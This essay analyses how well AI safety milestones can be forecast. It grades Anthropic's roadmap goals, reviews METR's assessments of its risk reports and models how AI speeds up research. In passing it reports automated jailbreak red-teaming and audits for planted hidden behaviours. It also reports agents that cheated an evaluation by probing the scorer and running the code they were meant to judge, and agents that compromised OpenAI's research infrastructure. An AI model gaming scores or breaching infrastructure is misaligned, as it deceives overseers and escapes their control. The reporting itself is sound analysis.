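Anthropic's 2027 interpretability goal is still open, but the company has also published a series of smaller safety goals, and most of their target dates have passed. These goals are in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public document required by version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The previous version committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it expects to do on its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the roadmap's goals as ambitious but achievable and "not hard commitments", though Anthropic promises to grade its progress on them openly.

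### Seven goals with dates

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists the goals the company has completed, changed or dropped, with their earlier wordings. Anthropic set five of them on 19 February 2026. One of these, on ambitious security projects, led to two more on 2 April. The table gives each goal's overrun ratio, calculated in days against the first target date.

| Goal | Date set (2026) | First target date | Stated confidence | Outcome | Overrun ratio |
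|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated red-teaming | 19 February | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Completed 6 October | 0.72 (229 days against 316) |
| Report on data retention | 19 February | 1 April 2026 | High | Completed 29 March | 0.93 (38 against 41) |
| Choosing and starting security projects | 19 February | 1 April 2026 | High | Completed by 2 April | At most 1.02 (42 against 41) |
| Policy proposals for governments | 19 February | 1 July 2026 | None given | Completed by 8 July | At most 1.05 (139 against 132) |
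| First phase of a study of extreme security | 2 April | 15 May 2026 | None given | Target moved, then "broadly" completed 30 September | 4.2 (181 against 43) |
| Prototype for verifying where model outputs come from | 2 April | 30 September 2026 | None given | Completed 30 September | 1.0 (181 against 181) |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | 19 February | 1 October 2026 | Moderate, but high for the alignment assessments apart from interpretability | Retired 19 October, partly met | None |

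Two of the six ratios are upper limits because Anthropic recorded only that it had finished by the date shown. The median ratio is about 1 and the mean is about 1.5. The mean was the same for the ten weapons that Marshall and Meckling studied, but all ten were late, whereas here one goal accounts for nearly all of the excess over 1.

Anthropic kept to its deadlines much better than the leaders of medical trials, who closed about 13 percent of their trials on time. But three of Anthropic's goals were to write a report, choose some projects and publish policy proposals. A company can nearly always finish such work if it assigns enough people, because the work doesn't require any discoveries.

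The red-teaming goal is more informative because Anthropic called it a research problem on which progress might be hard to predict. Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic protects its models with classifiers, which are separate models that block dangerous requests and answers. Its bug bounty pays outsiders who find a way past them (a jailbreak). The goal was to build an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty's participants combined.

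Anthropic compared its automated system with human bounty submissions on eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic finished 87 days early. The test was close to the one it had set itself in February, except that the original goal also covered chemical weapons and Anthropic reported the comparison only for biological ones.

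The one long overrun was in a study of how Anthropic's main workflows would operate under extreme security, with isolated networks. The company gave itself 43 days to list the components it would need and make a preliminary estimate of costs and timing. Ten days before the deadline, it moved the date to the end of September to free resources for a broader security effort. The study therefore took 4.2 times as long as first planned, though the ratio is 1.0 when measured from the revised plan. The delay came from the shift in resources rather than the difficulty of the work, and projects in the laboratories that Meadows and Marquis studied fell behind for the same reason.

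Anthropic's view of isolated networks also changed quickly. In May it doubted that they were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some of its models in isolated environments soon, but it had put little effort into the physical security controls that the project also called for.

The last goal in the table is the closest to alignment research, and the only one that Anthropic dropped. Claude's Constitution is a public document describing how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. As part of this goal, Anthropic promised to keep the Constitution up to date, check a sample of its training data against it, and assess its models' alignment using methods that included interpretability. It also promised to test its arguments about alignment thoroughly, probably by checking whether its assessments caught models it had deliberately misaligned.

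On 19 October, 18 days after the target date, Anthropic retired the goal while it considers which alignment goals are most effective. It had kept the document current, and interpretability had become an important part of its assessments, but it had tested its arguments less extensively than it intended. It also stopped routinely checking the training data, because the checks had found nothing that its other reviews missed. The data may have been fine, or the check may have been too weak, since the goal covered only problems that Claude could detect.

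Anthropic seems to have misjudged which parts of its alignment assessments would go better. It had high confidence in the parts that did not involve interpretability and moderate confidence in those that did, yet it reports more success with interpretability than with the testing. It had warned in February, however, that it would need more tests before it could call the assessments thorough.

The other confidence ratings are too few to judge. Anthropic succeeded at both goals it was simply "highly confident" about, but two successes out of two would happen 81 percent of the time if that phrase means a 90 percent chance and 36 percent of the time if it means 60 percent.

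The table also leaves out the goals that take longest. Anthropic (2026) lists five that were still open in October. Two are due on 1 January 2027: an automated system for investigating attacks, and central records of all critical AI development at the company. The broad security effort that delayed the study is due in July 2027, when Anthropic aims to have completed "a strong majority" of a list of improvements. The company thinks its models could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and expects to have met most of its goals by then. It still includes systematic alignment audits among them, although it has retired the goal that covered those audits.

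### An outside check on Anthropic's own grades

Anthropic chose these goals, set the dates and decided whether it had met them. It says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it can't achieve it. Outsiders can't fully check this, because only Anthropic's full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the unredacted roadmap.

METR has reviewed a related self-assessment, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). The report argues that the risk from misaligned models is low, partly on the grounds that severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Anthropic had promised to publish findings from its alignment goal in documents like this one, so METR's review is partly a check on that goal.

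In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They thought the evidence was far from enough to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

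Anthropic's alignment goal mostly listed activities, such as running assessments and publishing the findings. A company can do these on time whether or not they work, so Anthropic could have completed every task in the goal and still lacked good evidence that its models were aligned.

The October review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions.

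Outside checks are still hard to follow, even when evaluators get more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, draws on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's companion *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

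Reviews can still lead a company to correct itself. METR (2026) published a review of the matching section in Anthropic's February report, then updated it, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version as the update anticipated.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of verifying and auditing, because companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. The red-teaming goal comes closer to such a claim than most, because Anthropic described the comparison in advance and then reported a score that an outsider with access to the submissions could check.

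### The forecasting contest of 2021

Outside forecasters can't choose an easy goal or grade themselves when somebody else sets the questions and the answers are public numbers. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, arranged a contest that met these conditions on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Participants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The table compares their predictions for the first year with the results.

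| Benchmark | Task | Predicted for June 2022 | Actual | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classifying images altered to cause errors | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

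The results for mathematics and general knowledge were both outside the forecasters' 90 percent ranges. The best system had scored 6.9 percent on MATH when the contest began, and forecasters expected about 52 percent in June 2025. AI systems came close to that, at 50.3 percent, in about ten months instead of about 46, an overrun ratio of roughly 0.2. The size of the miss depended partly on luck, because researchers released the 50.3 percent result on the day the question closed.

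Steinhardt considered whether the contestants had done a poor job. The prizes were about $20 per person per question, and the platform limited the width of the ranges they could enter. But he had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score without such limits, and the 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast. He had expected slower progress than the contestants did, and suspected that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse.

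A reference class of earlier benchmarks might have shown forecasters that very low scores sometimes rise abruptly once researchers start working on a test. One reader pointed out afterwards that scores on LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, had risen from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year of its publication. That is almost the same jump, though it is a single case picked with hindsight.

Some forecasters did better in the next round. Steinhardt published his own predictions in July 2022, and a year later the MATH score was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU score at the 66th. Hypermind's participants again badly underestimated the MMLU score.

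### Robustness four years later

AI fell short of the forecast on only one benchmark in the contest, adversarial CIFAR-10, which was also the only one closely related to safety. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying, since it suggested that capabilities were progressing quickly and safety slowly. But one contest is weak evidence for that, and the shortfall was under four points, within the range forecasters had considered plausible.

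Later results support him better. The test uses small photographs, and an attacker may change every pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The score is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under a standard set of four attacks. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the most robust model on the main public leaderboard scores 75.3 percent. The best score rose by less than nine points in the four years after the contest's first deadline. The newest models in this part of the leaderboard date from 2024, so the best score has apparently not risen since. Meanwhile, AI systems went from 50 percent on MATH to more than 97 percent on 500 of its problems by 2025.

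Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images. The top robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6 percent of them correctly, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model, and the 98 models in its group average 12 points below. The average gap narrowed to 7.6 points when Bunzel compared each model with an ordinary one of the same design, though for many designs he had to use a similar one instead. A research team could therefore meet a robustness milestone on time by accepting a less accurate model, much as a weapons contractor could have met a schedule by delivering a weaker missile.

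The leaderboard is only a rough guide to safety research in general. Image classifiers are much simpler than the language models that companies now need to protect, and researchers may have stopped submitting models because they had moved to other work. But the slow progress fits with Anthropic's roadmap, where the early success was in finding weaknesses. An automated system that finds more jailbreaks doesn't by itself make Anthropic's classifiers harder to get past.

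### Other forecasts that somebody has scored

Very few other forecasts of safety progress have a published score. The State of AI Report, an annual review of AI, makes predictions and later grades them. Of the 57 graded predictions in its breakdown by topic, only three concern safety, and two of those came true. Coin tosses would do at least that well half the time.

Across all topics, the review's forecasts missed more often on timing than on direction. In 2023, for example, it predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. It marked the prediction wrong a year later, but the prediction later came true. Scoring after exactly one year treats a forecast that is slightly early the same as one that is completely mistaken, but a forecast of an alignment milestone may still be useful for planning if it is off by a year.

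Better-known forecasts from 2025 are mainly about capabilities. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, it reached 74.5 percent. In a survey that Epoch AI helped to analyse, respondents predicted 88 percent by the end of the year, and the best score was 81. These forecasters overestimated progress, whereas the contestants of 2021 underestimated it, so assuming that AI will progress faster than people expect is not enough to correct a forecast.

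One reader who followed 53 of the scenario's predictions for about a year found that most of those about capabilities were behind schedule, while those about safety, security and governance were doing better. The main example of the latter was a prediction supported by Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. That prediction was about a danger appearing, so its accuracy is not evidence that anyone can forecast when researchers will learn to deal with one.

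## Do past durations still apply when AI does part of the research?

People did nearly all the work in the projects described so far. If AI now does part of the work, forecasts based on how long those projects took could be too pessimistic. ARIA made a similar mistake when it planned to pay for capabilities that general AI models were about to acquire anyway. The change is clearest in mathematics, where researchers had already measured how long conjectures stay open when AI began to resolve them.

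### How fast conjectures fell in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had resolved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. It concerns how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, no language model had resolved even a somewhat famous problem before. In September OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, on the equations for fluid flow, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

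Navier-Stokes and Riemann are two of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, six of which were open at the start of 2026. The half-life studies imply that an open conjecture has about a 0.6 to 1 percent chance of being solved each year. Even at 1 percent, the chance that two or more of the six would be solved in the same year was about one in 700. The institute chose the problems in 2000, so later solutions could not have influenced the selection.

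Forecasters who knew about the earlier results were also surprised. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The historical rate implies about 5 percent for a full year, so they had probably allowed for some acceleration. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

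It is harder to say how much of the speed came from AI. Months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, with other mathematicians, who are still working through it. If it is correct, people would have settled the question at about the same time without AI. Alpöge also contributed a lot to his own proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises his account, in which he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

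We can't calculate a new hazard rate from the 706 results either, unless OpenAI says how many problems it tried, because a list of successes has the same survivorship bias as a list of finished curricula. But the old rate is clearly too low for conjectures that AI companies work on seriously. Estimating network outputs is the ARC goal most likely to benefit from AI, because it is the most precisely stated.

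### What AI companies have measured

In November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents finished the research tasks they were given without human help. The share rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the increase doesn't show exactly how much the agents improved.

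Agents' success rates also differed widely between types of task, at 79 percent for monitoring training runs for problems but only 25 percent for writing code to run and serve models. In its September report, OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output. By mid-August the agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, but OpenAI expected research as a whole to speed up by less than such figures suggest.

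Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February (Campbell, September 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models provided the ratings behind the estimate, so the figure is best read as a rough sign of rapid change.

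Judgement seems to be improving too. In an internal experiment, Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with the researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

These figures cover parts of the work, but a forecaster needs to know how much sooner the whole will be finished. METR tried to estimate this in its review of Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the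 speed-up, mainly by helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

### The bottleneck formula

A project can use AI heavily and still take almost as long as before. Suppose that AI speeds up a share *s* of a project's calendar time by a factor of *k* and leaves the rest unchanged. The project's duration is then multiplied by

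(1 − s) + s/k

This is a version of Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. If a project would last six years without AI, and AI speeds up the work that fills 60 percent of that time by a factor of ten, the multiplier on its duration is 0.4 + 0.06, or 0.46, and the project takes about 2.8 years. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would take 2.4 years.

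The table shows how long the six-year project would take under other assumptions.

| Share of calendar time sped up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.1 years | 4.4 years | 4.2 years |
| 60% | 4.2 years | 2.8 years | 2.4 years |
| 90% | 3.3 years | 1.1 years | 0.6 years |

Once AI is fast, the share of the work it speeds up matters much more than further gains in speed. If AI speeds up 60 percent of the work, going from ten times as fast to instant saves less than five months. Raising that share to 90 percent at ten times the speed saves more than a year and a half. In the 2.8-year version, the work AI doesn't speed up takes 87 percent of the time. OpenAI similarly expects the least automatable tasks in its own research to take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. It also says computing power may hold back progress more as other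 bottlenecks disappear.

The share has to be measured in calendar time, which can differ greatly from the share of tasks or working hours. If a researcher writes the code for the next experiment while waiting for the current one to finish, an agent that writes it in a minute saves effort but doesn't produce the result any sooner.

If 80 percent of a doubling in research speed is due to AI, as METR estimates, AI alone makes research about 1.8 times as fast. By the formula, it must then have sped up work that would otherwise take at least 44 percent of the calendar time. Claude led only 26 percent of the work, but the two figures are compatible because AI also speeds up work that people lead.

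Researchers disagree about how much faster people would have to work to double overall progress. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic estimated that this would take roughly ten times the approximately fourfold productivity gain it was seeing. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, disputes this and offers a guess that making researchers about five times faster would be enough. A model by the AI Futures Project implies about eight times.

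These guesses come from more complicated reasoning than the bottleneck formula, but the formula can roughly translate them into shares of calendar time. For a fivefold speed-up of people's work to double overall progress, that work must take up about 63 percent of the calendar time. The share is 57 percent for an eightfold speed-up and 51 percent for a fortyfold one. Fairly small differences in the share therefore change the required speed-up eightfold, and nobody has measured the share precisely.

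### AI agents on alignment problems

OpenAI's Superalignment team had hoped to build an automated alignment researcher, and two experiments at Anthropic tested something close to one. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes the first, in which Jan Leike, a former leader of that team, took part. The research problem was how to train a strong model when its only supervisor is weaker, as people would be when supervising a system smarter than themselves.

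The researchers scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The student is the strong model trained with the method, the teacher is the weak model, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. For example, if the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent, a student that is right 70 percent of the time has recovered half of the gap between them.

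Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of preferred chat answers, and their best score was 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy worked in its own sandbox, proposed ideas, ran experiments, and shared findings and code with the others. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 combined hours that cost about $18,000. This comparison doesn't give a value for *k*, because nobody knows how long the people would have needed to reach 0.97.

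The method that scored 0.97 also worked on two new datasets, for checking mathematics and computer code. Another of the agents' ideas worked on mathematics but not on code. The researchers also tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they drew out the model's own preferences badly, so the idea may still work at that scale.

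The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. An agent could find a correct answer by changing one prediction, resubmitting the whole set and checking whether the score rose. On the coding dataset, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise for without cheating.

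The second experiment covered ten common alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave each failure to five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and had another model check its code for cheating. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours.

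Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, using a geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. Because a geometric mean multiplies the shares together, a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The best methods closed between 26 percent of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96 percent, for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

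For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, after working up to eight hours on each. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people couldn't test or revise their ideas, and the best of about 150 noisy scores tends to overstate how good the method is. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Starting the agents from human ideas made no difference, which is stronger evidence that they needed little guidance on problems of this kind.

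In a smaller test that was closer to real development, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours the agent tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best closed 65 percent of the safety gap on the same ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The researchers warn that the result doesn't apply to alignment as a whole, because the agent was optimising exactly what they measured.

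### Proofs and alignment claims

People who think old durations are obsolete can point to all of this. Wen and colleagues argue that thousands of agents working in parallel could, in principle, compress months of human research into hours. Research is also speeding up while projects are under way. Suppose it runs at its old speed in the first year, twice that in the second and four times that in the third. A project that used to take six years would finish in two years and nine months, and a forecast based only on first-year speed would be more than three years too long.

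The main objection is that AI speeds up work whose results are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI ability, but cautioned that it may be smaller for tasks whose results are harder to verify. Alignment research includes many such tasks, and Anthropic calls measuring its success "enormously challenging".

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that a reliable check can let mathematicians accept a result sooner. Alpöge released the proof without an ordinary paper, as about 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had accepted all of it. According to Williams, the proof could be wrong only if every one of those programs had an unnoticed bug. Mathematicians accepted the result without first working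 out why the proof works, which they expect to take months.

No such program can confirm that a model is aligned. The idea that Wen and colleagues took to production looked excellent until they tried it on a larger model. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a company would normally want to do. They cite Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that automated researchers can be dangerous on problems that are hard to supervise, because people may not notice the errors. If checking takes more care as agents produce more results, it can take up a growing share of a project.

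Some safety results can be checked directly. An outsider can rerun ARC's comparison with sampling, and a proof can show that a piece of software meets its specification. But somebody still has to decide whether the specification covers what matters. OpenAI's definition of solving superintelligence alignment also required convincing the machine learning and safety community, which a proof checker can't do.

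Some research also has to wait for experiments to finish. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took half an hour. They expect harder failures to appear only when agents work on a task for days, and warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. An agent running one experiment at a time could finish at most 96 half-hour runs in the time it takes to finish a single two-day run.

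Other problems can't be studied properly until a more capable model exists. Faster AI development shortens that wait, but it also brings forward the deadline for the alignment work. If AI doubles the speed of both AI development and alignment work, a method that would have been a year late arrives six months late.

Security incidents can also slow research. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. In August it required its Astra model to run in more secure environments, and the computing power for experiments with Astra-class models fell by another 59 percent in the following week. Much of that computing power moved to other models, so total research slowed much less than research on the most capable models, which matter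 most for some alignment questions.

### Work in sequence and work in parallel

In 2022 Nate Soares of MIRI distinguished between alignment research that many people can do at the same time and research that has to happen in sequence because each idea depends on understanding the previous one. Adding researchers speeds up only the parallel part. He worried that work which brings powerful AI closer leaves less time for the sequential part, even if it also makes more parallel safety research possible.

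A simple formula shows why this matters. If a project needs *A* years of sequential work and *B* researcher-years of parallel work, a team of *n* researchers takes

A + B/n

years. Suppose *A* is 2 and *B* is 40. Ten researchers need six years, a hundred need about 2.4, and a thousand need just over two. If AI agents are only extra researchers, the two sequential years set a limit that no number of agents can break.

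Extra agents may also be less useful than extra people, because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. When Wen and colleagues gave all nine agents the same open-ended instructions, the agents soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as having the student learn from its own answers. Assigning each agent a different direction prevented this and raised scores. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, 98 percent of the methods for sycophancy used essentially the same training technique, although a narrower range of ideas didn't seem to hurt scores. A thousand agents would probably explore far fewer ideas than a thousand independent researchers.

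The best reply to Soares's worry is that AI can shorten sequential work too, if an agent takes hours over a step that takes a person weeks. The Riemann hypothesis looked like a sequential problem. Tao said in March that it was prized partly because a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or an unknown connection between two areas. Eight months later it had a proof. When the Redwood post describes making researchers five times faster, it also means the speed of a single line of thought, so it doesn't treat AI simply as additional staff.

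How far this carries over to alignment depends on why the steps have to happen in sequence. Faster thinking helps if each step requires hard thinking, but it helps much less if each step requires an experiment on a model that doesn't exist yet, or a decision that people want to take time over. MIRI's abandoned research was probably closer to the first kind, and a project to learn whether a training method keeps working over several generations of models is closer to the second.

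### Plans that already count on AI

Old overrun ratios may still apply when AI speeds up research, because teams may plan for the speedup. If a team made its plan before AI could help, its project may finish early, with a ratio below 1. If the team already assumed that AI would do much of the work, it can still be too optimistic, including about how much AI will help.

Suppose a team expects AI to make 60 percent of a six-year project ten times faster, and promises a result in 2.8 years. But AI can speed up only 30 percent of the work, because the rest consists of waiting for training runs and checking results. The project then takes 4.4 years, which is much shorter than six, but the overrun ratio is 1.6, slightly worse than the average for the weapons that Marshall and Meckling studied.

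## What does a forecast for one alignment milestone look like?

Suppose a research group starts a programme in January 2027 and plans to finish it by the end of 2030. It wants to build an audit method that finds most of the faults in a leading AI model, both those that researchers planted and those that arose in ordinary training. Real past results can help to forecast this imaginary programme.

### Deciding what counts as success

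The goal is still too vague to forecast. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, 2025) reported that an AI agent found seven of ten behaviours planted in test models, which arguably already meets the first half of the goal. Other tests have been harder. On AuditBench, an agent with the best set of tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tried found the hidden behaviour in 58 percent of attempts, compared with 35.5 percent for an agent that could only chat with the model. An attempt counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right.

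The score also depends on how researchers plant the fault. The same tools succeeded in 87 percent of attempts on AuditBench models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On models that had learned from examples and then had the strictest training against confessing, the tools were little better than chatting with the model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) studied 163 models with planted biases in clinical settings and found that the more often a model put its bias into words, the more often an audit that relied on the model's outputs found it (correlation 0.79). A group that builds its own test models could therefore make the test easy without meaning to.

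Suppose the group agrees on a test before it starts. Outsiders will plant faults in 50 copies of a leading model, using several methods, and keep the details secret. The audit method has to identify at least 40 of them. For natural faults, whose total number nobody knows, the group will audit a leading model before its release, and outsiders will record every serious fault that anyone finds in the following year. The method passes if it had already found more than half of them. This test still misses faults that nobody finds, and the result arrives a year after the audit, so everyone has to agree to treat the audit date as the date the milestone was reached.

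No single reference class fits this milestone well. Researchers can measure how well a tool finds planted faults, as they can measure the performance of other research tools, but finding natural faults in a model that may hide them could require a new idea.

### Ten weapons and a list of conjectures

One approach is to multiply the four-year plan by the overrun ratios of the ten weapons that Marshall and Meckling studied. This gives durations of 4.4, 4.8, 4.8, 5.2, 6, 6, 6, 6.4, 8 and 10 years. All ten are longer than planned, and seven are six years or less. The median is six years, which would put completion at the end of 2032.

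The figure of seven in ten is less reliable than it looks. Three of the weapons fall exactly on the six-year deadline because Marshall and Meckling rounded their ratios to one decimal place, so a deadline one month earlier would lower the figure to four in ten. Ten weapons is also a small class, although they say that studies of many more weapons tended to confirm their results.

The ten weapons projects at least had original schedules similar to this one. Their delays and ratios together imply that planners expected them to take between about two and six years, and close to four on average. But these were engineering projects. If the four-year plan slipped by the average delay of spacecraft that started from laboratory technology, it would take about seven years.

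A pessimist might compare the milestone with an open conjecture instead. With Bergal's half-life of 117 years, the chance of a solution within *t* years is

1 − 2^(−t/117)

which is 2.3 percent in four years, 3.5 percent in six and 5.8 percent in ten. This is probably too low, since audit methods already work some of the time, while a conjecture can stay open for a century with no partial result that anyone could use. The conjectures are still worth including in case natural faults turn out to be a much harder problem than planted ones.

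### Forecasting from the field's own record

A forecaster who trusts neither comparison can use only the fact that researchers have worked on the problem for some years without solving it. The usual starting point is a question that Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, asked about the sun. If all we know is that the sun has risen on each of *N* days so far, how likely is it to rise tomorrow? Laplace assumed that the daily chance was constant but unknown, and that every value between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the start. After *S* successes in *N* trials, his **rule of succession** puts the chance of success in the next trial at

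(S + 1) / (N + 2)

For something that has never happened, this is 1/(N + 2).

Laplace's rule is hard to apply to research because a year of research is not obviously a trial. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. The rule puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at 33 percent if a trial lasts a decade and 48 percent if it lasts a year, and nothing about earthquakes favours either length.

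Their solution is to treat time as continuous. Suppose that successes arrive at an unknown rate of λ per year, so that the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−λT). We start with a uniform prior on the yearly rate, which means treating every rate as equally likely. After *T* years without success, low rates have become more plausible, and the probability density of λ is T e^(−λT). To get the chance of no success in the next *m* years, we average e^(−λm) over this distribution:

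∫ T e^(−λT) e^(−λm) dλ = T / (T + m)

where the integral runs over all rates from zero to infinity. The chance of at least one success in the next *m* years is therefore

m / (T + m)

The chance reaches 50 percent when *m* equals *T*, so a problem that has been open for ten years has even odds of staying open for another ten.

The answer depends on the year from which *T* is counted. Research on the safety of modern machine learning systems took off around 2016. Counting from the end of that year, *T* is 10 when the programme begins, and the chance of success is 4/14, or 29 percent, within four years and 6/16, or 38 percent, within six. Counting from the end of 2000, the year MIRI was founded, *T* is 26 and the chances fall to 13 and 19 percent. Someone who thinks serious work began with the auditing agents of 2025 could count from the end of 2024 and get 67 and 75 percent.

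Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule is too optimistic when the record is short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait. With a uniform prior, a rate of ten successes a year starts out as likely as one per century, and it takes many years without a success to correct for this.

Laplace's rule may also be too optimistic when the record is long. Sempere (2023), in *Measure is unceasing*, listed 206 open conjectures and used the rule to predict how many of them mathematicians would solve. The 90 percent ranges were 6 to 16 within three years, 11 to 24 within five, and 23 to 40 within ten. Bergal's half-life implies about 4, 6 and 12 for the same list, so Laplace's rule predicts nearly three times as many solutions from similar data. Sempere planned to check the predictions as each date passed. Because AI systems have solved so many conjectures in 2026, the later checks will not show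 how well the rule works when people do the research alone.

### Adding a judgement about difficulty

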